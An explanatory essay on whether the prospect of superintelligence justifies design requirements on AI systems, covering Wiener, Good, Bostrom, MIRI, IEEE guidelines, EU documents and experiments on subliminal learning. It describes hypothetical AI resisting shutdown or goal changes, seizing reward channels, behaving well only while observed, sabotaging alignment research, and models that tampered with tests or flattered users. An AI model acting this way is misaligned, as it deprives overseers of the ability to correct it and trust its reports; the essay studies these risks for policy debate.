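# Superintelligence as a Reason for Design Requirements on AI Systems

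## The argument from superintelligence to design requirements

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far outperforms the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system, but some researchers, legislators and AI companies treat its possible arrival as a reason to regulate today's systems, particularly how they work, such as whether an operator can shut them down or whether people can follow their reasoning. The ideas behind these proposals date from the 1960s. They form an argument of five steps, and many people accept some of the steps but reject others.

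Definitions of superintelligence vary. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) defines it as a system that greatly exceeds human cognitive capacities and can bring about revolutionary technological and economic advances. *The Problem*, a position paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), defines it as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including military ones. The difference would matter in a statute, because a rule built on MIRI's definition could miss a system that outperformed every scientist but was mediocre at military planning.

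Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar than superintelligence, because it only has to match humans across most cognitive tasks. Many expect AGI to lead to superintelligence through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors. In its full form, this happens without human involvement. Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers or users intend. Loss of control means that humans can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The argument is mostly about badly aligned systems that nobody can switch off, since one that anyone can switch off is a faulty product.

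A design requirement is an obligation that a system have a certain property. For example, California's SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in 2024 and the governor vetoed, would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely. A process requirement obliges the developer to do something but leaves the design open. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and report serious incidents. A prohibition forbids building the system at all, and MIRI wants a worldwide one. These categories can overlap. A duty to prove a system safe before building it has the form of a process requirement, but it amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to produce the proof.

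### Wiener, Good and Bostrom

The earliest of the three founding texts is *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. It starts from learning programs for checkers, which by then could beat the people who had written them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Wiener argued that a machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after it has done it, so people cannot assume, as he thought the public did, that they can always interfere with what they have built. If we cannot efficiently interfere once the machine is running, he wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

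The condition in that sentence is about speed. Wiener's argument did not require a machine cleverer than its makers; he expected that for a long time there would be some level at which the human brain was better. His example of a wrong purpose is a bottle factory that runs for maximum output until its owner is bankrupt. He also saw a weakness in relying on an off switch, which he compared to ataxia. A patient with ataxia has working muscles but falls over because he cannot sense the position of his limbs. Similarly, operators who have a switch but lack information may not know until too late when to use it.

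The British mathematician Irving John Good brought superior intelligence into the argument five years later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, which would bring about an "intelligence explosion". It would be the last invention humans need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Organism.earth's collection of Good's quotations omits this proviso. The paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and Good did not conclude that anyone should slow down. He also thought it more probable than not that one would exist before 2000, an error that is a reason for caution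 about other predicted dates.

Good treated docility as a condition, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people must secure it before a system becomes superintelligent. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that a system with unfriendly goals and superhuman ability would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences, so humanity would "only get one chance" to put a method of control in place. He does not argue that a breakthrough is near. He also did not ask for legislation at first. The Register (2015) reported that he considered it premature to involve governments in international symposiums or treaties, and wanted research on the control problem instead. The argument was originally addressed to researchers, and the demand for law was added later.

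### The five steps

1. The general capability of AI systems is rising fast and may pass the human level.
2. A more capable system with a wrong goal is harder to correct.
3. The properties that keep a system correctable must therefore be present before that point.
4. Developers who compete with one another will not supply those properties reliably.
5. The law should therefore require them now.

Step 1 is a forecast. MIRI supports it with the record of narrower systems, such as the Go programs that went in about a year from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. It also points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons. These facts make it hard to explain why progress would stop at the human level in particular, though neither proves that general ability will follow the same course.

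The figures from 2026 are more relevant, though each is less reliable at its upper end. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Its *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, put GPT-4 (released in March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. It then put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but said in May, in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that its current tasks cannot support reliable estimates above 16 hours.

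ARC-AGI-3 tests AI models in small interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the test was released in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7%, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with context-management features designed by OpenAI. It is difficult to say what a model itself can do when the software around it changes its score by 37 points.

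AI has progressed just as quickly in mathematics. The best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a problem set from the research group Epoch AI, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Between those dates, Epoch updated the set to address errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores are not strictly comparable. The test can also measure little further progress, because the best score is now close to the maximum. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research, up from under 1% in February, though Anthropic's own models made the ratings. There is disagreement about whether any of this is the start of recursive self-improvement.

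The gains are large on any reading, but most are on tasks with answers that someone can check, and how far they carry over to other work is an open question. Step 1 would fail if progress plateaued for a long time, or if superintelligence arrived too late for a law written in the 2020s to have any bearing on it. Late arrival is a bigger problem for the legal argument than for Bostrom's, which needed only that superintelligence might arrive at some time this century.

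For step 2, MIRI gives a technical argument. To finish a long and difficult task, a system has to keep working toward a result when circumstances upset its plans. The better it does this, the more it treats anything in its way as an obstacle to get around. A person who wants to change the system's goal is an obstacle, because the current goal will fare worse after the change. Shutdown is also an obstacle. The system doesn't need a survival instinct or feelings about its makers to behave this way. MIRI's example is Stockfish, a chess program that changes its tactics freely but never stops trying to win. Wiener had described the same tension more bluntly, saying that complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together.

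MIRI's claim that solving long-horizon problems is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour is the doubtful part. A critic can accept that a useful system must persist at a task but deny that it must resist the person who calls the task off. Human contractors are persistent, and most of them stop when the client cancels. If developers could show that successive models reliably obey correction as capability rises, step 2 would fail. MIRI answers that good behaviour under observation is weak evidence, since a system that intended to seize power would also behave well until it had the opportunity. That answer has some force, but it also means that very little a developer could observe would count against the step, which is awkward for a technical claim.

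Step 3 is also technical and concerns timing. Bostrom argues, as already mentioned, that control cannot come after the system has a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate everyone else. MIRI adds that many alignment problems do not appear at lower levels of capability, so engineers would have to solve them on the first attempt that counts, without the usual cycle of failure and repair. Wiener made an early version of this argument. He pointed out that a learning machine that controlled nuclear weapons could not learn from real wars, because enough wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. Its builders would have to train it on war games, and if the rules of the game misstated what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the nation's survival.

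Gradual progress would weaken this step if it brought visible failures and time to fix them at every stage. The step's own supporters create a second difficulty. A property needed before superintelligence may not have to be in today's products, and in a TED talk quoted in The Daily Grail's *Philosopher Says We Should Begin Planning Now*, Bostrom conceded that developers may be able to add some elements of control only once they know the system's architecture. And if the dangerous faults are invisible in weaker systems, inspecting a weaker system cannot confirm that the required property will be there when it matters. A stronger case for MIRI's version of step 3 therefore makes it harder to write a design requirement that anyone can check. Experiments can partly settle whether built-in properties last as systems grow more capable.

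Step 4 is an economic argument. According to Bostrom and colleagues, developers racing to be first would spend less on safety research, be less willing to accept delay while they install and test control methods, and avoid methods that use a lot of computing power or make the product worse. The developer bears the burden of precautions that benefit the whole world, and pollution problems have the same structure. As evidence, MIRI cites the conduct of one company several years ago. OpenAI announced a team for aligning superintelligence in July 2023 and disbanded it ten months later amid resignations. The team's head, Jan Leike, complained that the company had starved it of resources.

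Commercial interest also favors controllable systems to some extent. Customers do not want an agent that ignores instructions, and a firm that sells one will lose business or face lawsuits. If buyers, insurers and courts rewarded controllability strongly enough, step 4 would fail. But a market rewards the properties that buyers notice. It will reduce faults that appear in ordinary use fairly well, but it will do little about the faults at issue here, which appear only at a level of capability no product has reached. A national law is similarly limited, because it binds domestic developers but does not change their race with foreign ones.

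Step 5 is a moral and political judgement that does not follow from the other four steps alone. It assumes that a state may impose definite costs now to prevent an uncertain harm later, and that a legal duty on design would work better than alternatives such as public research money, liability rules and process requirements. Someone can accept steps 1 to 4 and still think that a legislature would choose the wrong property and write it into law, where it would be hard to change. MIRI rejects step 5 for a different reason. It has no confidence that anyone can give a superintelligence the right goals with present methods, so it regards a rule requiring such goals as useless. It asks governments to create an "off switch" for AI development as a whole, under which officials would track the relevant hardware, confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites, and be ready to halt it.

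### A small probability of a very large loss

The argument does not need every step to be likely. Suppose someone gives superintelligence a 25% chance of arriving while the law is in force (step 1). They think there is a 20% chance that it would then have a wrong goal and resist correction unless its developers had built in safeguards (step 2), and a 20% chance that developers left to themselves would have omitted them (step 4). Multiplied together, these come to a 1% chance of catastrophe. Suppose further that a design requirement passed today would avert one such catastrophe in ten (step 3). If the catastrophe would kill all of the roughly eight billion people alive, the expected saving is

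0.01 × 0.1 × 8 billion = 8 million lives.

At one million dollars per life, far less than American regulators normally assume, that is worth 8 trillion dollars. A requirement that cost 100 billion dollars would repay this eighty times over, and would break even if it lowered the probability of catastrophe by one part in 80,000. So a person who thinks superintelligence is unlikely, and the requirement unlikely to work, can still favour the requirement.

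All the inputs here are invented, which is critics' first objection. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases to count and no accepted theory to derive them from. The estimates that MIRI collects vary too widely to ease this concern. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, has said both 10% within twenty years and more than 50%. Leike's 2023 estimate was between 10% and 90%. MIRI's research leadership puts the probability above 90% if governments do not act.

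The form of the reasoning is also suspect, whatever the numbers. When the possible loss is large enough, nearly any measure can be justified, even a silly one, as long as someone grants it a one-in-80,000 chance of helping. Pascal's wager follows the same pattern, since an infinite reward makes belief in God the better bet at any odds above zero. The standard reply to Pascal, that there may be an equally large stake on the other side, applies here too. I. J. Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. If a design requirement had even a 0.1% chance of delaying an invention without which humanity would perish, the expected loss would be 8 million lives, which would cancel the requirement's whole advantage. Bostrom and colleagues give a less exotic example, in which a faster transition might bring medical advances in time to save people alive today.

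These objections are strongest against someone who starts from a tiny probability of catastrophe. At 5% or 10%, the reasoning is close to ordinary insurance, and governments regulate dams and reactors over much smaller chances of much smaller disasters. The assumed one-in-ten chance that the rule works deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. People often argue about the probability of doom, but hardly anyone estimates how much a given requirement would reduce it, even though the answer depends just as directly on that estimate. The answer also depends on what the requirement would sacrifice. A working shutdown mechanism costs little compared with the value of the industry, so a modest probability of catastrophe is enough to justify one if it does any good at all. Justifying a worldwide ban takes a much higher probability, because a ban gives up the medicine and economic growth along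 with the danger.

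## Ethically Aligned Design: safety that may be hard to add later

A guideline is even less demanding than a shutdown mechanism because it is voluntary. In December 2016 the IEEE, a professional association of engineers with more than 400,000 members, published a first draft of its guidelines, *Ethically Aligned Design* (2016). More than a hundred people contributed, and one of the eight chapters deals with AGI and superintelligence. The IEEE invited comments and hoped to turn parts of the text into technical standards. A second draft followed in December 2017, according to IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback*, a collection of public comments. The committee behind the chapter was chaired by Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Richard Mallah of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. Given their affiliations, it is unsurprising that the chapter contains steps 2 and 3 of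 the argument almost unchanged.

### What the chapter asks of designers

The chapter names four issues and attaches "candidate recommendations" to each. The first is that unintended behaviour becomes more dangerous as a system becomes more capable. The committee took several examples from research on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Such a program might seize control of the channel that delivers its reward, or try something disastrous to find out what happens. A capable enough program might also gather resources and, as in step 2, resist shutdown.

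To prevent these failures, IEEE recommends that research teams contribute to safety research and build tools that let operators understand a system's reasoning. Teams should also develop risky systems inside secure test environments and make sure that a system fails gracefully when its inputs are hostile or its abilities rise suddenly. The last recommendation, and the closest to a design requirement, is that a system should be corrigible, meaning that its operators can shut it down and modify it, and that it helps them do so or at least does not resist. The chapter includes no test for any of this, so an engineer could not tell whether a system was corrigible enough to comply.

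The second issue is retrofitting, or adding safety to a system that already exists. The committee reasoned that how easy a system is to align depends largely on how it was built. Its difficult example was the human brain, which natural selection produced by keeping small changes that worked. Brains are hard to understand, and it would be very hard to re-engineer one so that people could trust it with unchecked power. At the other extreme is an imaginary AI that is perfectly rational and easy to understand. Real systems fall in between, and teams will find it hard to switch methods once development is far along. The committee therefore wanted teams to start with a method that produces systems that are easy to align.

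Ethically Aligned Design also distinguished safety by design from restraint. A system is not safe by design if it has strong incentives to manipulate its operators and only limits on its possible actions prevent it from doing so. Boxes, monitors and tripwires (tests that trigger a shutdown) should be fail-safes rather than the first line of defence. The industry largely did the opposite. Developers of frontier models rely on gradient descent, which adjusts billions of numbers in small steps until the output improves, and which the committee had grouped with trial and error.

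The other two issues have more to do with institutions. Ethically Aligned Design recommends that review boards of impartial experts follow a project from its start and step in at events they have agreed on beforehand, such as rapid self-improvement or a failure of corrigibility. It says researchers should share their safety work openly, though perhaps not their other results, and accept Bostrom's norm that superintelligence should serve all humanity. The committee also had a more demanding aim, which was for designs to turn out well regardless of the moral character of the people running them.

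The editors left the chapter out of the first edition of IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* (2019) "for timing reasons", along with the chapters on autonomous weapons and extended reality, and left open the possibility of publishing it later. Timing may be the whole explanation. Still, the edition that engineers and legislators went on to cite lacked the chapter that based design demands on superintelligence. It kept other demands, such as that people should always be able to discover the basis of a system's decision, and justified them by human rights and well-being. Artificial General Intelligence Inc., which had an obvious interest in the matter, had objected to the chapter's premise in its response to the first draft, arguing that nobody had shown AGI to be anywhere close. That objection was fair at the time but is weaker now.

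### When late correction works

The committee's main evidence that safety may be hard to add later is an analogy with the programming language C. C stores text as a row of characters with a zero at the end, without recording its length. A program that copies the text keeps going until it reaches the zero, even if it has filled the space for the copy. The extra characters overwrite neighbouring memory, and an attacker who chooses them carefully can take over the machine. IEEE suggests that C's developers might have avoided this weakness if they had considered security as well as memory use and elegance.

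This example shows how much damage an early design choice can do, but it is a poor example of damage that designers could have foreseen. C dates from 1972, and the first famous attack to exploit such an overflow, the Morris worm, came in 1988. C's designers would have had to anticipate a worldwide network with many hostile users. Storing the length of each string would not have been enough either, since C does not check the bounds of any array. Late correction has also worked better than the analogy implies. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24%. Its engineers left most of the old code alone and wrote new code in safer languages.

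C was hard to correct because so many programs depended on its architecture. A neural network poses a different problem because its architecture spreads its abilities across billions of numbers, so nobody can take out the faulty part and replace it. What a model has learned from its training data is also hard to remove, and it is easier to leave dangerous documents out of the data beforehand. Users can be an obstacle too. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that the company restored the old model to paying customers within days.

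On the other hand, developers added one of modern AI's most useful properties, the ability to follow instructions, late and with little extra computing power. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, continued whatever text it received and often ignored instructions. In 2022 the company's researchers trained it further on human ratings of its answers. Raters then preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to those of the original, which had 175 billion. Even for the largest version, the extra training took less than 2% of the computing power of the original training. Developers can also make repairs quickly after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter its users, days after introducing it.

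In both of these repairs, people could see the fault, the developer controlled the model, and the model did nothing to prevent the change. A developer that has published a model for download has already lost some of that control. The committee was worried about a system that hides its faults or resists correction, so the retrofitting claim combines two claims. The first is that late fixes often cost more. This has good support, but it only shows that delay can waste money. The second is that late fixes may become impossible. This depends on step 2 of the argument, and the history of C cannot support it because a programming language does not resist replacement.

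Designing safeguards early also risks designing them for the wrong kind of machine. In 2016 the committee was thinking largely of programs that pursue an explicit objective. Six years later the leading systems were chatbots, whose most obvious faults were making things up and flattering people, and the chapter discusses neither. The older concerns returned when developers began training language models on programming tasks with reinforcement learning, and some models learned to tamper with the tests instead of solving the problem. A law that closely followed the chapter in 2016 would have seemed misdirected for years, until failures like these made it seem prescient. It is also unclear whether built-in properties last as models become more capable, though experiments can partly answer this.

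### Asilomar, the European Parliament and the EU expert group

Other bodies made similar demands in the same years, but relied on superintelligence as a reason to very different degrees. Superintelligence is most prominent in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list of 23 principles from a conference in California. By the institute's count, 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other people signed the list. Under Principle 10, designers should build highly autonomous systems so that people can be sure the systems' goals align with human values. Under Principle 22, systems that improve or copy themselves in a way that could lead to rapid growth should be subject to strict safety and control measures. Principle 21 makes the effort to reduce a risk proportional to its expected impact, so a large enough potential loss can justify precautions even when its probability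 is small.

Principle 19 is a carefully worded caution against strong assumptions about upper limits on AI. It doesn't depend on superintelligence coming, so someone undecided about step 1 could sign. Principle 6 is so cautiously worded that it is weak. Under it, AI systems should be verifiably safe "where applicable and feasible", which excuses any system whose safety nobody knows how to verify, and those are the systems the longer-term principles are about. A 2023 California resolution repeats the principles (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*, 2023), but a resolution of this kind imposes no duties on developers.

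The European Parliament came closer to making law with its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which asked the European Commission, the body that drafts EU legislation, to propose a directive on robots and liability. One recital acknowledges that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity in the long term, and a later paragraph calls it essential that humans have control over intelligent machines at all times. An annex contains a model licence under which designers should build in "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)", make a robot's decisions traceable, and obtain a favourable opinion from an ethics committee before testing it in a real environment. The annex also asks for reversibility, meaning the robot's program should identify which actions it can undo and how.

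The Parliament did not connect the recital about surpassing humans to the kill switch, and concern about ordinary machines malfunctioning could have led to the same clause. Under the licence, the switch also has to be "consistent with reasonable design objectives", so a manufacturer could argue that it spoiled the product. The licence was only a model, and the code of conduct beside it was voluntary. Deccan Chronicle's *Robots and artificial intelligence* gives the vote as 396 to 123, whereas the European Parliament's official summary, *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives it as 451 to 138. The majority was large on either count, but the Commission could decline to act as long as it gave reasons.

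The expert group that the European Commission appointed to write AI ethics guidelines openly disagreed about superintelligence. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) has a chapter on critical concerns. The European Humanist Federation's *EHF comments on EU ethical guidelines for artificial intelligence* lists covert AI systems, mass scoring of citizens and autonomous weapons among them. The chapter also covers longer-term possibilities, such as AGI that improves itself. *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, quotes the group as acknowledging that it "did not reach agreement" on how far these areas raise concerns. An earlier, leaked draft had contained "Red Lines", uses of AI that should not happen in the EU at all. The Commission received over 500 comments on the published version.

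The final guidelines, from April 2019, kept a short passage on longer-term concerns but moved superintelligence and AGI into a footnote. According to the footnote, some people count them among such concerns and many others find them unrealistic. The group recommended assessing these concerns regularly because their impact could be high, but based no design requirement on them. Although the group did not settle the dispute, the accompanying checklist includes a mild version of the off switch, in a question about whether the system has a stop button or another way to abort an operation safely. Binding European duties on models that might escape human control came later.

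### Human accountability as a reason for design duties

The computer scientist Virginia Dignum served on the EU expert group, and IEEE lists her on its initiative's executive committee. Her book *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2019) justifies duties such as providing a stop button without relying on any forecast. On her account, an AI system is something people make for a purpose, so people remain responsible for what it does, however autonomous it is. They must be able to explain and justify its decisions to the people they affect, which is possible only if others can inspect how the system works and which data it uses. Designers should therefore start from a value such as fairness, choose a norm that interprets it, and turn that norm into a function of the program, recording each choice so that others can challenge it.

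The European Parliament had asked the Commission to explore whether the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. Dignum's account is incompatible with this idea. A practical reason to side with her is that a company could otherwise shift its liability onto a machine that owns little or nothing.

A person who rejects steps 1 and 2 can still accept Dignum's reasoning, which makes it a safer basis for legislation than Bostrom's. But accountability mostly works after the event, through courts, compensation and lost jobs, so it offers little protection against an accident that leaves nobody able to hold anyone to account. Dignum's reasoning also supports a weaker stop button, one that has to work when a machine malfunctions but not when a superintelligence is trying to keep people from using it. Supporters of Dignum and of Bostrom could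 therefore vote for the same clause in a law and then disagree about whether any product satisfied it.

### Writing a specification for a superintelligence

Requirements engineering is the part of software engineering concerned with finding out what people need from a system and stating it precisely enough for someone to build. Kaindl and Ferdigg (2019), in *Superintelligence Safety*, treat alignment as a problem of this kind. They compare it to the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold without considering that this would include his food. In Bostrom's equivalent, a superintelligence given the task of making as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips.

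Even when people know exactly what they want, it is hard to specify it for a machine. Ordinary language is ambiguous. "Can you produce paperclips?" may be a question or a request. Formal logic removes that sort of ambiguity, but someone still has to connect the symbol for a paperclip to objects in the world, which leaves room for misreading. Incompleteness is worse, because Kaindl and Ferdigg see no general way to ensure that a specification is complete. If step 3 is right, nobody would have the chance to repair an omission in the next version.

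Language models have made the first half of this problem look easier than it did in 2019. A chatbot asked for paperclips can work out that the customer doesn't want the planet destroyed to make them. But a system can know what someone wants without pursuing it. Kaindl and Ferdigg, following Bostrom, point out that even a perfectly stated goal may not be enough, because the builders must also make the system pursue it.

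They then review requirements on the construction itself, using the control methods that Bostrom had divided into two groups. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by boxing it or setting tripwires. Engineers can probably write these limits as constraints using existing methods. Motivation selection shapes what the system is trying to do, for example by giving it explicit rules or limiting its ambitions, and is much harder to specify. This is awkward for IEEE, because engineers know how to specify the boxes and tripwires that its committee wanted as fail-safes, but not the goals that would make a system safe by design.

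The difficulty shows up in the standard formula for a requirements problem, which in simplified form is

K, P |~ G, Q, A

Here K stands for assumptions about the world, G for goals, Q for quality constraints and A for preferences. Engineers have to find P, a set of plans that satisfies G, Q and A given K. The symbol |~ means that the conclusion follows unless new information overturns it. For a lift, G might be that passengers reach their floor, Q that they wait less than a minute, and A that they prefer a smooth ride to a fast one. K would include the strength of the cable, and P would be the control program.

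All the goals in G belong to people. That is fine for a lift, which has no goals of its own. A superintelligence would probably have some, and Kaindl and Ferdigg expect it to form new ones while it runs, so they call for a new theory that covers both kinds of goal. They do not supply one. A simple attempt would write S(t) for the system's own goals at time t and require that

K, P, S(t) |~ G, Q, A for every t from launch onward.

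Engineers could in principle check S(0), the goals at launch. Later goals depend on what the system learns and decides, so engineers would have to prove something about goals that do not exist yet. They could avoid this by fixing the goals permanently, but then the system would not be corrigible, because nobody could correct a mistake in its goals.

The European Parliament's resolution has a simpler answer. According to one recital, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics must apply to designers, producers and operators because the laws cannot be converted into machine code. A legislature can impose such a duty, but that does not help a designer fulfil it if the designer does not know how to give a machine the right goals.

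## Whether today's design choices carry over to far more capable systems

A law that cites superintelligence as its reason for regulating today's systems depends on the assumption that today's design choices will still matter when superintelligence arrives. The retrofitting argument in Ethically Aligned Design depends on the same assumption. Five positions on this assumption recur in the debate, and they differ on whether superintelligence will come from present methods, how suddenly it will arrive, and which of techniques, AI systems or institutions will last.

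### Five positions

Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, argued in 2016 for work on "prosaic" alignment. The word refers to the assumption, explained in AISafety.info's *What is prosaic alignment?*, that developers will reach AGI by scaling up existing techniques, without any fundamentally new idea about intelligence. Christiano did not claim to know this, but argued that if it is true, there is less time to prepare than in any other case, and researchers can already run experiments on the kind of system that will matter. If they tried hard to align such systems and failed, they would have evidence for persuading others to hold back. If the assumption is true, rules about how companies train models today would also apply to the predecessors of superintelligence.

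Christiano also expects some warning. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. If so, people would live for years with systems somewhat short of superintelligence, and that gradual course would weaken step 3 of the argument.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI expect safeguards that work on weak systems to fail when capability jumps. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but cannot reach for repairs after launch. Their main evidence that a safeguard could pass its tests and still fail later is human evolution. Natural selection favored people who passed on their genes, and for most of history the things people wanted, such as sex and sweet food, served that end well. Then people became clever enough to invent contraception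 and artificial sweeteners, which nobody watching early humans could easily have predicted. Similarly, a model might follow instructions today only because, at its present level of ability, that is the best way to achieve whatever goals its training gave it.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because natural selection could not inspect a brain or plan ahead, whereas developers can look inside a model, however imperfectly, and retrain it when it does something they dislike. But they have to notice the problem while they can still correct it, so the dispute with Christiano is largely about how abrupt the jump in capability will be. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, most design requirements are pointless.

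Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who left Meta in 2025 to found his own company, thinks that superintelligence will come from a different kind of system. One of his arguments against language models is arithmetical. A model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

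(1 − e)^n

If e is 0.1%, this is 37% for an answer of 1,000 tokens and about 0.005% for one of 10,000. The argument is weak where it says "irrecoverably", because current models often notice a mistake halfway through a calculation and fix it. They also now solve mathematical problems that take many thousands of tokens. LeCun's other argument, that text contains too little information about the physical world, has held up better. He says that a four-year-old has already taken in about as much data through the eyes as a large language model reads in training.

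LeCun's preferred design has a model of the world that predicts the results of each possible action, and a set of objectives, including guardrails, that the system cannot change. So he sees a use for built-in safety, but thinks a legislature would be requiring it in the wrong kind of system. A duty to keep a chatbot's written reasoning legible would mean little for a system that doesn't reason in words. A duty to keep a shutdown mechanism would carry over more easily if the law still covered the new system. It might not, because laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, and a better method might need much less of it.

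Jan Leike thinks people do not have to align a superintelligence themselves. In 2023, when he and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's team on the problem, they planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and use many copies of it to work out how to align its successors. Leike, who has since moved to Anthropic, argues that judging research is easier than producing it, so people could check the work of a system somewhat better at research than they are. On this view, trustworthiness has to carry over to the AI systems that do later safety research. A safeguard in today's models would matter if it made those systems honest, even if it were never built into a superintelligence.

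In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) list three ways this plan could fail. The automated researcher might sabotage the work, or people and machines might find no solution. They focus on the third, in which everyone is honest and the research looks convincing but contains a systematic error that neither people nor AI systems notice. They consider this likely because much alignment research has no clear test of success. The developer would then go ahead with confidence, whereas it would at least be aware of the failure if no solution had been found.

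The fifth position is that institutions and standards outlast techniques. It comes from a policy literature that tried to settle a dispute between people worried about present harms, such as biased algorithms, and those worried about superintelligence. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two sets of concerns are connected because the norms and institutions people create for present systems will shape how they handle later ones. A regulator that has learned to audit hiring software, for example, will already have staff, legal powers and practice in getting answers from companies.

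Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone, in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), objected that "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four questions: how capable the systems are, how soon their effects will come, how certain those effects are, and how extreme. Video recommendation algorithms already exist, for example, but their effect on how citizens form political opinions could take decades to appear. Separating these questions is useful for law because a requirement justified by superintelligence may bind a company next year, even though it concerns very capable systems and uncertain, extreme effects.

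Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas (2021) then proposed that the two camps cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the idea of an incompletely theorized agreement from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who noticed that judges often agree on a ruling while disagreeing about the principle behind it. Dignum's supporters and Bostrom's supporters would have such an agreement if they voted for the same stop button for different reasons.

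Laboratory experiments cannot test this position, so its evidence has to come from history. In 1938, after a poisonous medicine had killed about a hundred Americans, Congress required manufacturers to show that new drugs were safe before selling them. That duty has since applied to thousands of drugs that nobody had thought of at the time. By contrast, the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, from 2021, regulated AI mostly by its use, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models after chatbots became popular. Since the drug safety duty adapted to new technology better than the AI Act's categories did, these cases support giving a regulator powers more than giving it a detailed list of required properties.

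### Traits that pass between models

Experiments can provide more evidence about the other positions, though none of them tests a superintelligence, because nobody has one. Even with one to test, researchers often could not score the results, because they would not know the right answer. MIRI's point about good behaviour under observation also applies, because none of these experiments gave a model a real opportunity to take power.

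In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) restates the method. Researchers tell a language model, the teacher, that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything other than numbers. They train another copy of the same original model, the student, on the remaining answers and ask it for its favourite animal. The student sometimes acquires the teacher's preference for cats, although its training data never mentioned them. Cloud and colleagues reported that misalignment could pass to a student in the same way.

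They explained the effect by the shared starting point. In simplified form, let d be the small change to the original model's parameters that produced the teacher. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the original's by about Jd, where J records how the output responds to each parameter. A student that starts from the same original and takes one small step towards copying the teacher's output changes by s = ηJᵀJd, where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together gives

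d · s = η|Jd|² ≥ 0

A positive value means the student has moved partly in the teacher's direction. The input can be about anything. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds.

Later researchers disagreed about how general the effect is. Nief and colleagues studied LoRA, a form of training that takes less compute because it leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. They found that the effect was strong only for add-ons of a certain size and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. In one setting, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when its system prompt matched the one from training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed it, compared with 8.9% before training. *Reproducing and Evaluating the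 Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirms the original finding but reports that one model, Ministral, did not show the effect.

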